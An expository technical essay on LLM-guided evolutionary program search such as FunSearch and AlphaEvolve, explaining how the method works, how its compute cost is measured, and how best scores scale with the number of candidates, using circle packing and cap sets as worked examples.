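# How discoveries scale with compute in LLM-guided evolutionary program search

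## What is LLM-guided evolutionary program search, and how are its results and costs measured?

LLM-guided evolutionary program search looks for good computer programs by repeated trial and selection. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and code and can write programs on request, proposes a changed version of an existing program. An evaluator, which is ordinary code, runs the new version and scores it. High-scoring programs are included in the next request to the model, and the cycle repeats, hundreds of times in some searches and millions in others. The approach descends from genetic programming, which evolved programs long before language models existed but relied on random edits or on mutation rules that experts wrote for each problem.

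Google DeepMind built the two systems that most later work starts from. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolves one short function at a time and set a record on a problem in combinatorics. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) described FunSearch's successor, which evolves whole files of code and improved the best known result on about a fifth of more than 50 mathematical problems. OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve's main ideas. ShinkaEvolve is another open system, designed to use few model calls.

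The method suits problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check, and where imperfect answers can be scored by how good they are. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score a proof that is nearly right.

Packing circles meets both conditions, and this section uses it as the example throughout. The task is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. An answer is 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle. For a circle with centre (x, y) and radius r, the evaluator checks that x and y both lie between r and 1 − r. For each of the 325 pairs of circles, it checks that the centres are at least as far apart as the sum of the two radii. If every check passes, the score is the sum of the radii. AlphaEvolve raised the record from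 2.634 to 2.635, and other systems have since slightly exceeded that.

### One cycle of the search

A run is one complete search from a starting program, with its own random seed. The starting program can be crude. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave ShinkaEvolve one that only places tiny circles at fixed positions.

The cycle begins when the harness, meaning the software around the model, chooses one or more parents from the programs it has stored. The simplest rule, known as greedy, always takes the best program so far. FunSearch leaves more to chance. It groups programs that got identical scores on every test input, and picks group i with probability

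P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),

where s_i is the group's score and T, the "temperature", sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. At T = 0.1, a program that packs circles to a sum of 2.5 is about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as one that reaches 2.4. At T = 0.02 it is about 150 times as likely. FunSearch lowers T steadily as programs accumulate, then resets it and starts again. Within the chosen group it favours shorter programs.

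Next, the harness builds the prompt that goes to the model. FunSearch's prompts contain two parent functions in ascending order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, followed by a function header for version 2, which the model completes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two parents worked better than one and that more than two added little. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain much more: the problem description, several earlier programs with their scores, the output of past evaluations and, if the user wants, excerpts from the research literature.

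The model then writes either a complete new program or a set of edits, each giving a block of existing code and its replacement. In circle packing, for example, an edit might replace a square grid of circles with staggered rows. Most systems keep the model's weights fixed during the search, but a few update them using the scores they obtain, which is called test-time training.

The evaluator runs the resulting program and scores it. A program that crashes, exceeds its time limit or returns overlapping circles gets no credit, but it still counts as one candidate. Since evaluation can be slow, AlphaEvolve lets users arrange tests in a cascade, so that only candidates that do well on quick early tests go on to slower ones. The search depends on the evaluator measuring what the user wants. If a scheduling evaluator rewards speed but never checks that every job has run, a program can score highly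 by leaving jobs out, and such a program is called an evaluator exploit.

Finally the harness stores the candidate with its score, and the candidate may become a parent in its turn.

In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) ran the greedy rule on circle packing ten times with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, generating one candidate per round for 512 rounds. They divided every score by 2.635 so that 1.0 matches AlphaEvolve's result. The model wrote two kinds of program. The first kind arranges circles of equal radius in rows, which wastes space in the corners, and never scored above about 0.89. The second kind starts from the same rows but then calls a standard numerical optimiser to shift the centres and adjust the radii, and reaches about 1.0. In one run, the first optimiser-based program appeared at round 13 and raised the score from 0.56 to 0.84; by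 round 24 the score was 0.998. Another run, with the same model, prompt and evaluator, produced only programs of the first kind for 437 rounds, including a stretch of 233 rounds with no improvement. An optimiser-based program then raised its score from 0.82 to 0.98.

These runs were as deep and as narrow as 512 candidates allow. Depth is the number of successive rounds, each of which can build on the last. Breadth is the number of candidates or runs tried side by side without using each other's results. Under the greedy rule, a budget of C candidates is split into T rounds of N candidates, so C = T × N. Setting T = 1 puts every candidate in a single round from the same prompt. This is independent sampling, also called best-of-N, and it is the natural baseline for testing whether the evolutionary part of the method is worth using.

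### Islands and archives

A greedy search can get stuck early on a poor kind of program, as the second of those circle-packing runs did for most of its length. Most harnesses therefore keep a diverse set of parent programs.

FunSearch uses an island model, which divides its programs into groups, called islands, that all start from the same program and evolve independently. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This amounts to running several small experiments in parallel, abandoning the stuck ones and letting the promising ones run longer.

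Another is the MAP-Elites archive, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, before language models were used in this kind of search. The user picks a few features by which solutions can differ, and these define a grid. Each cell keeps only the best solution found so far with its combination of features, so a new solution has to beat only the one in its own cell. For circle packing, the features might be the length of the program and the number of different radii it uses. A crude first attempt with varied radii could then stay in the archive while rows of equal circles still scored higher, and later edits could improve it. Mouret and Clune argued that reaching a better solution to a hard problem often requires going through worse ones, which a search that keeps only the best solution would discard.

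AlphaEvolve's program database and OpenEvolve both draw on these two devices. Whether the variety helps within a small budget depends on the task. With 512 model calls and Qwen3-8B, Xing and colleagues got an average of 0.9985 on circle packing with the greedy rule and 0.828 with OpenEvolve, using the same prompt. On a task about spacing points in the plane, with the larger Qwen3-14B, OpenEvolve scored slightly higher than the greedy rule, at 0.995 against 0.982.

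### What the programs do

In circle packing, the search can look for an arrangement of circles in different ways. It can evolve the construction itself, with the model editing the 78 numbers directly. It can evolve a constructor, a program that computes the arrangement from a rule, like the rows above. Or it can evolve a search algorithm, which gets a fixed amount of computing time and returns the best arrangement it finds. The optimiser-based programs are simple cases of this last kind.

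Constructors work well when good solutions have a pattern. FunSearch, for example, found a program a few lines long that generates a combinatorial object of more than 200,000 vectors. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) suggests that searching among programs favors simple solutions, and so tends to avoid the many messy arrangements that are hard to improve but not very good. Mathematicians can also read a short program. The FunSearch team noticed a symmetry in one evolved function, restricted the search to objects with that symmetry, and got a better result.

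For solutions without much symmetry, Novikov and colleagues had more success with search algorithms. They gave each evolved program the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Early programs tended to make large gains from a rough start, while later ones made fine adjustments. Counting only the programs understates how many constructions a search tries, because one slow and expensive model call can produce a program that tests millions of them on cheap processors. A search with a thousand candidate programs may therefore have examined billions of constructions.

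### Tasks that recur in this literature

Many studies use the same few problems. Most of the mathematical ones come from a set compiled by Novikov and colleagues. Several systems tasks, which involve running computers and networks, come from *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) also uses one of these, PRISM.

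| Task | What the search must produce | Score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 26 circles in a unit square, no overlaps | Sum of the radii | Higher |
| Cap sets | Vectors of length n with entries 0, 1 or 2, no three of which sum to zero modulo 3 | Number of vectors | Higher |
| Heilbronn triangles | 11 points in a triangle of area 1 | Area of the smallest triangle that any three points form | Higher |
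| Erdős minimum overlap | A step function h on [0, 2] with values from 0 to 1 and total area 1 | Largest value of ∫h(x)(1 − h(x + k))dx over all shifts k | Lower |
| Uncertainty inequality | An even function that is negative at zero, as is its Fourier transform | Product of the two distances from zero beyond which the function and its transform stay non-negative | Lower |
| First autocorrelation inequality | A non-negative function on [−1/4, 1/4] | Peak of the function convolved with itself, divided by its squared area | Lower |
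| Max-min distance | 16 points in the plane | Largest distance between two points divided by the smallest (papers usually give the square) | Lower |
| Sums and differences of sets | A finite set of whole numbers, including 0, with largest member m | 1 + log(d/s) / log(2m + 1), for d distinct differences and s distinct sums | Higher |
| Kissing number | Unit spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central one without overlapping | Number of spheres | Higher |
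| Transaction scheduling | An order for a batch of database transactions that avoids conflicts | Time to finish the batch, or throughput | Less time, more throughput |
| Cloudcast (broadcast planning) | A plan for sending data between clouds | Transfer cost | Lower |
| PRISM | A scheduler for servers that run language models | Goodput, the rate of useful work | Higher |
| Spot-instance scheduling | A policy for running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time | Money saved, with every deadline met | Higher |

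The mathematical scores are exact properties of an object, and anyone can check them. A systems score usually comes from a simulator, so it is only as accurate as the simulator's model of the real network or database.

### Three measures of yield

Discovery yield is what a search produces for its cost. The commonest measure is the best score. If f(x_{i,s}) is the score of candidate s in run i, the best-so-far score of that run after t candidates is

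M_i(t) = max f(x_{i,s}) over s = 1, …, t,

and the best across k runs is the largest of M_1(t), …, M_k(t). Neither can fall as the search goes on. A plot of best-so-far score against effort therefore always rises or stays flat, even when the model's later candidates are no better than its early ones.

The best score doesn't show how much luck contributed to it. Xing and colleagues complain that, for most systems, researchers publish only the best of an unspecified number of runs. That result shows what is possible with luck but gives users little idea of what to expect from a single run. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) is an exception that reports averages and standard deviations, though over only three runs per system.

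The hit rate is the share of runs that reach a stated target, such as a new record, and it indicates how much a result depends on luck. In eight dimensions, 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the system's largest cap set, a hit rate of just under 3%. The hit rate depends heavily on the target. On a related problem, every FunSearch run beat the previous record, and 60% of them found an object of the largest possible size.

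The last measure is the number of problems on a list for which the search improved the known result. Of the three, it is the closest to a count of discoveries, but perhaps the easiest to misread, because it ignores the size of each gain. AlphaEvolve's gain on Erdős minimum overlap, from 0.380927 to 0.380924, counts the same as its much larger gain on sums and differences, from 1.1446 to 1.1584. The total also depends on who chose the problems and how much earlier researchers had worked on each one.

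### Units of cost

Xing and colleagues found published runs ranging from about 150 model calls in a ShinkaEvolve run to 204,800 candidates in a run of ThetaEvolve, which uses test-time training. Comparing such runs requires a common unit, but the literature uses at least seven different ones.

Candidates are the easiest unit to count and the most widely reported. The number of model calls can differ from the number of candidates, because a harness may retry a failed call or make extra calls to plan the next step. Counting tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, also accounts for the length of each call. Length matters because an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, which tend to grow, while a prompt for independent sampling contains only the task.

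A token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. To compare across sizes, Xing and colleagues use effective FLOPs, a count of arithmetic operations:

FLOPs per call = 2 × P × (prompt tokens − cached tokens + output tokens),

where P is the number of the model's parameters in use. Cached tokens are the opening part of a prompt that the server has already processed for an earlier call and need not process again. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt of 10,000 tokens with 8,000 of them cached, and an output of 2,000 tokens. The call costs 2 × 8 billion × 4,000, or 6.4 × 10¹³ operations. A 14-billion-parameter model would need 1.75 times as many for the same call. The formula is of little use for commercial models whose parameter counts are secret.

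None of these units includes the compute used by the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues point out that when every candidate gets the same fixed time limit, total evaluator time is proportional to the number of model calls. Evaluation can account for a trivial share of the total compute or most of it. Checking a circle packing takes a moment, whereas AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single candidate.

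Wall-clock time, the elapsed time of a run, depends heavily on how much work can be done in parallel. Georgiev and colleagues varied AlphaEvolve's parallel threads from 2 to 20 on an autocorrelation problem. With more threads, AlphaEvolve beat the old record sooner but used more model calls in total. Gideoni and colleagues gave every method $20 per problem. Two simple baselines finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

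The dollar cost of a run depends on model prices and the mix of models used, both of which change. When Gideoni and colleagues restricted ShinkaEvolve to Google's Gemini 2.5 models, $20 paid for 500 to 800 rounds, while the system's original circle-packing run cost about $12 for 150 rounds. Reported costs mostly exclude human labour. Cheng and colleagues report one hour and at most $5 for a Cloudcast run, and note that this leaves out the few hours to few days that a researcher spends on the prompt and the evaluator.

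The choice of unit can decide which method looks better. In a hypothetical circle-packing example, search A is evolutionary and works through one candidate at a time, using 20,000 tokens for each. Search B samples candidates independently across 50 machines, using 4,000 tokens for each. In both searches, every candidate uses its full limit of 100 seconds in the evaluator and takes three minutes in total, including the model call. A reaches a score of 2.20 after 10 candidates and 2.60 after 100, while B reaches 2.52 after 100 and 2.61 after 500.

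| Equal budget for each search | Search A | Search B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates | 2.60 | 2.52 | A |
| 2 million tokens | 2.60 (100 candidates) | 2.61 (500 candidates) | B |
| 10,000 seconds of evaluator time | 2.60 (100 candidates) | 2.52 (100 candidates) | A |
| 30 minutes of wall-clock time | 2.20 (10 candidates) | 2.61 (500 candidates) | B |

The programs and scores are the same in every row, but B is better for someone who pays mainly for model calls, and A is better for someone whose evaluator is an expensive simulation. Such reversals occasionally happen in practice. Oved and colleagues made fifteen comparisons of evolution with independent sampling, first with equal numbers of candidates and then with equal numbers of tokens. Only one result reversed when they switched to equal tokens. OpenEvolve on Cloudcast went from 2% ahead of independent sampling to 1% behind,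 a gap small enough to be chance.

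## How should the best result grow with the number of tries?

Some searches have a definite goal, such as a cap set larger than the record, and each candidate either reaches it or doesn't. Suppose that every candidate has the same chance p of success and that none of them learns from the others. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p, and n candidates all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

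1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small, this is close to 1 − exp(−np). With p = 1/1,000, a search succeeds about 10% of the time with 100 candidates, 63% with 1,000, and 95% with 3,000. In *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe*, a mathematical analysis of LLM-guided program search, Ellis and Castro (2026) derive the same formula for independent sampling.

The formula applies to whole runs as well as single candidates. In FunSearch's experiment on eight-dimensional cap sets, 4 of 140 runs succeeded. At that rate, someone repeating the experiment would need 24 runs for an even chance of at least one success and 104 for a 95% chance.

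Failure is weak evidence that more tries will also fail. If each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the first thousand will all fail 37% of the time, and the next thousand will still have a 63% chance of including a success.

### From one problem to a list of problems

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled one model up to 250 times on each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. The share of issues with at least one correct solution rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. This rise is much slower than the formula suggests, since 20 samples would have solved 97% of the issues if each had a 15.9% chance per sample.

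The issues differ in difficulty, of course, and the easy ones drop out first. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what this does to the average. The simplest case is a list of problems whose values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unsolved after n samples is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

So each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with the number of samples n, but the average over problems falls only as a power of n. After n samples, most unsolved problems have p below roughly 1/n, and if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1/n of all problems are in that range. More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls as n^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average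 follows a power law only if the density has this form. With b = 0.3, multiplying the samples by ten only halves the unsolved share.

Strictly, their power law is for the negative logarithm of the share of problems solved, which nearly equals the unsolved share when the unsolved share is small. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, fitted this form to sampling data from several models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competitive programming problems, the fitted curve gives about 2% solved with one sample, 10% with 100 and 24% with 10,000. For the same model on a set of mathematics problems, the fitted curve gives 26%, 83% and 97% at the same sample counts.

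Brown also tried to forecast the results of 10,000 samples from far fewer samples. Estimating p separately for each problem doesn't work well, because a problem with no successes so far gets an estimate of zero, which implies that it will never be solved. A formula that mixed a few values of p had an average error of 22.61%, compared with 3.84% for the power law.

The power law holds only when the set of problems includes ever harder ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found an exception in data on jailbreaking, where people try repeatedly to get a model to answer a harmful request. Llama 3 8B answered every request within the sampling budget, so there were no very hard cases, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law. If we count discoveries over a list of open problems, the exponent therefore depends as much on how difficulty is distributed across the list as on the search.

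### The best of many scores

Most searches in this literature have a continuous score and no fixed target. As a rule of thumb, the best of n independent candidates scores close to the level that only one candidate in n exceeds. How fast the best score grows with n therefore depends on the upper tail of the score distribution and hardly at all on the typical candidate.

By a classical theorem, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can follow only three kinds of limiting distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) matches these to light tails such as the normal distribution's (Gumbel), heavy tails that fall off as a power (Fréchet), and tails that end at a limit (Weibull). The table gives the expected best score for one example of each. In the heavy-tailed example, the chance of exceeding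 a score x is 1/x³. In the bounded example, the highest possible score is 1 and the chance of coming within g of it is g³.

| Independent candidates | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Heavy tail | Bounded at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13.5 | 0.911 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 29 | 0.959 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 63 | 0.981 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 135 | 0.991 |

If scores are normally distributed, increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 1 million raises the expected best score from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The leading term for n candidates is σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation, but it overestimates the expected best at realistic values of n. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴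 standard deviations, which is accurate for n up to 100 million. By the paper's companion formula, the best of 1,000 candidates varies between searches by about 0.35 standard deviations, more than half the expected gain from testing ten times as many.

If the score distribution has a heavy tail, with the chance of exceeding x falling as x^(−α), the best score grows as n^(1/α), where n is the number of tries. In the example, every thousandfold increase in tries multiplies the best score by ten. In the bounded case, the gap to the limit also shrinks as a power of n, by a factor of ten for every thousandfold increase.

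A circle-packing score can't exceed that of the best possible arrangement, but while a search is far from that limit, its best score can grow for a long time as if there were none. The scoring formula also affects the shape of the growth curve. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) scores a transaction schedule as a million divided by one plus its finishing time. Cutting the time from 400 to 300 adds about 830 points, and cutting it from 200 to 100 adds about 4,900. A steady fall in finishing time would therefore look like accelerating progress.

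Real score distributions are also lumpier than any of these examples. In circle packing, programs that place equal circles in rows score at most about 0.89, while programs that use an optimiser reach about 1.0. Within either kind, progress depends on the upper tail of the scores. Moving from the first kind to the second is more like hitting a fixed target. Suppose one candidate in 200 is of the better kind. Half of all searches find one within 138 candidates, but 8% still have none after 500, and their best-so-far curves would appear to have levelled off at 0.89.

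### What feedback changes

Evolutionary search differs from independent sampling because a good candidate becomes the next starting point, which shifts the distribution of later candidates. In a toy example, the best program needs three ingredients, each building on the one before, and any edit has a 1-in-100 chance of adding the next. Independent sampling has to get all three in a single candidate, which has a one-in-a-million chance. A greedy search can keep each ingredient as it arrives, so it needs about 300 candidates on average.

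Two changes make the task harder for the greedy search. One adds a gap, where the second ingredient lowers the score until the third is also present. A single edit must then add both, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The other change adds a dead end instead of a gap. A different edit, with a 4 in 100 chance, scores as well as the first ingredient but allows no further improvement.

| Chance of finding the best program | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
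|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Greedy, every ingredient raises the score | 8% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| Greedy, with the gap | 0.4% | 9% | 63% |
| Greedy, with the dead end | 4% | 20% | 20% |

The gap only delays the search, since extra candidates eventually cross it. The dead end is worse for a single run, because four runs in five take the wrong edit first, and those runs fail however many candidates they generate. Splitting 10,000 candidates into ten separate runs raises the chance of success from 20% to 89%, because each run now counts as one try in the formula for repeated tries.

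Feedback still beats independent sampling in every row, but only because, in the toy model, a single try almost never produces the best program. Suppose instead that one try in 500 from the original prompt produces the best program, while one in 25 produces a mediocre program that scores better than the starting one. Once the mediocre program is in the prompt, suppose the model imitates it and writes the best program only once in 20,000 tries. With 1,000 candidates, independent sampling then succeeds 86% of the time and greedy search about 9%. This loss of variety also occurs in practice. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) found that parallel sampling generally produced more diverse sets of programs than sequential search.

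In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) prove related results about a model that repeatedly attempts a long reasoning problem, criticising each failed attempt before the next. If each of n steps is correct with probability at most p, a single attempt succeeds with probability at most p^n. When the criticism identifies the earliest wrong step often enough, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with n. When it identifies only errors in the second half of the attempt, the chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve for exponentially many attempts. Encouraging a wrong step strictly lowers the chance of success. Their model concerns self-criticism rather than evaluator scores, but the dead end described above lowers the chance of success in a similar way, because a good score encourages the wrong first step.

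Trying more candidates per round reduces the number of rounds needed, but past a certain point it greatly increases the total number of candidates. In the toy task with no gap or dead end, one candidate per round takes about 300 rounds on average. Ten per round take 31 rounds and about 310 candidates in total, so the tenfold parallelism requires almost no extra candidates. A hundred per round take 4.7 rounds and about 470 candidates, and a thousand per round take 2.8 rounds and about 2,800 candidates. Beyond that, adding candidates saves rounds only when a single edit happens to add two or three ingredients at once. Such edits are rare, so ten thousand per round still take 2.1 rounds and about 21,000 candidates.

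Lehre and Sudholt (2019), in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds*, prove a limit for older evolutionary algorithms that mutate strings of n bits without favoring particular bits or values. With λ candidates per round, such an algorithm needs at least on the order of λn/ln λ + n ln n evaluations to find a chosen target, and therefore at least on the order of n/ln λ rounds. Going from a thousand candidates per round to a million only halves that bound on rounds. The theorem doesn't apply to LLM-guided search, because a language model's edits draw on what it has learned about code. But the limit arises because candidates in the same round can't use each other's results, which is also true of LLM-guided search.

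There is no comparable growth law for LLM-guided search, and Ellis and Castro explain part of the difficulty. They prove that the best score so far doesn't determine the chance of improving on it if prompts draw on earlier candidates and the model responds differently to different candidates. For example, two circle-packing runs may both have a best score of 0.82, one with rows of equal circles and the other with a half-tuned optimiser, but have quite different chances of improving. A curve fitted to one run's scores leaves out this information about the candidates.

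### Slow growth or a plateau?

The three curves below agree at 100 and at 1,000 candidates. The first grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, n. The second rises toward a limit of 1.10, and its distance from that limit shrinks as a power of n. The third flattens out at 0.905.

| Candidates | Logarithm | Power-law approach to 1.10 | Plateau at 0.905 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
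| 300 | 0.848 | 0.853 | 0.852 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.200 | 1.041 | 0.905 |

Between 100 and 1,000 candidates, the curves never differ by more than 0.01. Telling them apart would require a standard error of roughly 0.004 in the average score, which takes about 150 runs if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. With budgets up to 10,000 candidates, a handful of runs would be enough. The range of budgets matters more than the number of points on the curve, and is best measured as the ratio of the largest budget to the smallest.

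A long flat stretch in one run is poor evidence of a plateau. If candidates are sampled independently and never tie, each is equally likely to be the best, even when scores are heavy-tailed. The second half of the search therefore has a 50% chance of bringing no improvement, and the last nine-tenths has a 10% chance. Counting the first candidate, a search of 1,000 candidates sets about 7.5 new bests on average, and a search of a million sets only about 14.4. A stuck greedy run is similar, because while its parent stays the same it is in effect sampling independently from one prompt, and it may still find a rare improvement.

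In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues ran each of three search strategies 40 times for 200 rounds on five tasks and saved every score. From such data, one can calculate the expected best score of k runs after any number of rounds up to 200, without running anything again. If the 40 runs are sorted by best score, lowest first, the j-th run is the best of a random group of k with probability C(j−1, k−1)/C(40, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The expected best is the sum of the runs' best scores, each weighted by this probability. For large k, the estimate depends heavily on the top run, which has half the weight at k = 20 and all of it at k = 40, so the curve can't show what a 41st run might add.

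For independent sampling, one can also fit the tail of the score distribution directly, using only the scores above a high threshold. The fit gives a shape parameter that is positive for a heavy tail, zero for a light one and negative for a bounded one. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) applies this method to image search, where similarity scores can't exceed 1. An unconstrained fit still sometimes gives a positive shape parameter, which would mean the scores have no upper limit, so the paper rules out positive values in advance. Extrapolations of program search should likewise build in whatever is known about the limit of the score.

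Even when a plateau is real, its cause may be unclear. Ellis and Castro distinguish the highest score a model could reach with any prompt from the highest it can reach with the prompts a given harness builds. The first limit tells us little if taken literally, because a language model may give some tiny probability to almost any program. It makes more sense as the best score within any budget that someone might actually pay for. Neither limit can be observed directly, so Ellis and Castro infer which one applies by changing one component at a time.

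Their experiments, with 60 rounds per run, include a task of packing irregular tiles into a small rectangle, scored by density. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, finished close to 44 under all three search methods, which suggests that the model limited its score. Two closed systems that combine several models also scored around 44 under one search method but had medians of 68 to 71 under another, so the search method caused their plateau at 44.

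On a second task, finding a grid path that reads the same in both directions, none of the 286 runs scored above zero. The models had written substantial and often relevant programs, but the evaluator gave no credit for nearly valid paths. Because every candidate scored the same, the search had no basis for selecting among them. Ellis and Castro's first recommendation is to award partial credit.

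## What did FunSearch get from millions of samples?

FunSearch's best-known results concern cap sets, in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions the record was 496 vectors until FunSearch found a set of 512.

A related question is how fast c_n, the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, grows with n. The growth constant is the limit of c_n^(1/n). Before FunSearch, mathematicians had shown that this constant was at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756. The best lower bounds came from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. Each vector in an admissible set has n entries, w of them non-zero, and no two vectors have their non-zero entries in exactly the same places. The number of vectors is therefore at most the number of ways to choose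 w places from n. I(n, w) denotes a set that reaches this limit, so I(12, 7) has 792 vectors and I(15, 10) has 3,003.

For both questions, FunSearch evolved a short priority function that scores every possible vector. Fixed code then goes through the vectors from highest score to lowest and adds each one that breaks no rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a slower, better one and used on the order of a million samples to get their results.

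### Hit rates and cost

We estimated earlier that finding a cap set of size 512 would take 24 runs for an even chance and 104 for a 95% chance. Those estimates come from n = ln(1 − chance) / ln(1 − p), where n is the number of runs and p is the success rate of 4 in 140.

Four successes are too few to estimate p precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 7.2%, so a 50% chance of at least one success might take anywhere from 10 runs to about 90, and a 95% chance from about 40 to about 380. If each run generated a million programs, FunSearch generated about 35 million programs for every set of 512 it found.

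FunSearch found the full I(15, 10) in 2 of 5 runs, and the interval around that rate runs from 5% to 85%. The result took about two million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating the experiment would take 15 GPUs and 5 CPU servers for two days and cost $800 to $1,400. At 2.5 runs per success, each full set would cost $2,000 to $3,500. This figure is rough, partly because the estimate assumes the open model StarCoder, which never found the full set in five runs, while the successful runs used Google's Codey.

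Runs that fell short were still useful. All 15 runs on admissible sets, across three sizes, improved on the old bound of 2.2180.

### How the score rose

*Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024), a critical review of FunSearch, gives figures that the FunSearch team supplied from the best I(15, 10) run. The last column of the table shows the lower bound on the growth constant that each set gives under the construction described in *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025). For a set of s vectors, the bound is 2.219486 × (s/3,003)^(1/450).

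| Model calls | Vectors short of full size | Size of set | Bound, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 | 1,842 | 2.2170 |
| 840 | 468 | 2,535 | 2.2186 |
| 88,548 | 75 | 2,928 | 2.2193 |
| 1,732,100 | 0 | 3,003 | 2.2194 |

The first 840 calls, 0.05% of the total, produced 60% of the gain in size and were enough to beat the old bound. The last 1.6 million calls produced 6% of the gain and raised the bound by about 0.0001. Some slowing was inevitable, since no set of this kind can have more than 3,003 vectors. This was the fastest of five runs, so a typical run would have needed more calls to reach the same sizes.

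Once a set is full, only a larger n or a different w can improve the bound. FunSearch later found partial sets for n = 21 and n = 24, which gave bounds of 2.2200 and 2.2202.

### What each component contributed

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also removed one component of FunSearch at a time and repeated the I(15, 10) search five times for each version. They plotted the average score over about 2.5 million programs.

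| Version | Full sets found |
|---|---|
| Full method | 2 of 5 |
| One parent program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: every program sampled from the initial prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton: the model writes code that lists all the vectors in order | 0 of 5 |

The hit rates alone are weak evidence that the full method is better. If a version with no successes were as good as the full method, both successes would still fall among the full method's five runs 22% of the time. The average scores are more informative. The full method had the highest average, and the skeleton and evolution made the most difference. The search still found large sets with a single island.

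The version without evolution is a weak form of independent sampling. Its prompt contained only a function that returns zero for every vector, without the code that builds and scores the set. Even millions of samples from that prompt give little evidence of how well a modern model would do with a full description of the problem.

Another control replaced the language model with random edits that inserted, deleted or changed operations from a fixed list of arithmetic and array functions. The team adjusted the rules to try to make FunSearch's best programs reachable, but kept finding operations they had left out. Even after more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 vectors of full size, and the scores had levelled off. FunSearch's best run was only 75 vectors short after 88,548 calls, so on this problem random edits did worse even with more than 500 times as many tries. But the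 plateau may reflect the list of operations more than the number of tries. The list has no if-statements, for example, and they make up most of FunSearch's program for I(15, 10).

### What people added

The skeleton, the fixed code around the priority function, let the model concentrate on ranking vectors and ensured that even a poor ranking produced a valid set. It also left less room for programs to exploit the evaluator. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that asking a model for code is particularly prone to such exploits, probably more so than evolving more restricted kinds of object.

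The other human contribution was noticing a symmetry. FunSearch had found a full I(12, 7), which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. More samples at that size couldn't have raised it further, because the set was already full. The researchers read the function, then evolved it further with a small penalty for giving high priority to vectors that the fixed code would reject. This made the function's logic easier to follow. They saw that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and rotating the entries within a group never changed a vector's priority. They checked that the resulting set had the same symmetry, guessed that larger symmetric sets existed, and rewrote the skeleton to search only for those.

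For I(15, 10), building in the symmetry cut the number of items to rank from 3,075,072 vectors to 2,432 short codes, each standing for a group of vectors. In the team's tests, FunSearch found I(15, 10) only with the symmetry built in.

The random-edit control is another indication of how much the symmetry helped, since that search used it too. A set 240 vectors short of full size implies a bound of 2.2190. If the best random run came close to that, random edits with the symmetry beat the 2.2184 that the language model reached without it.

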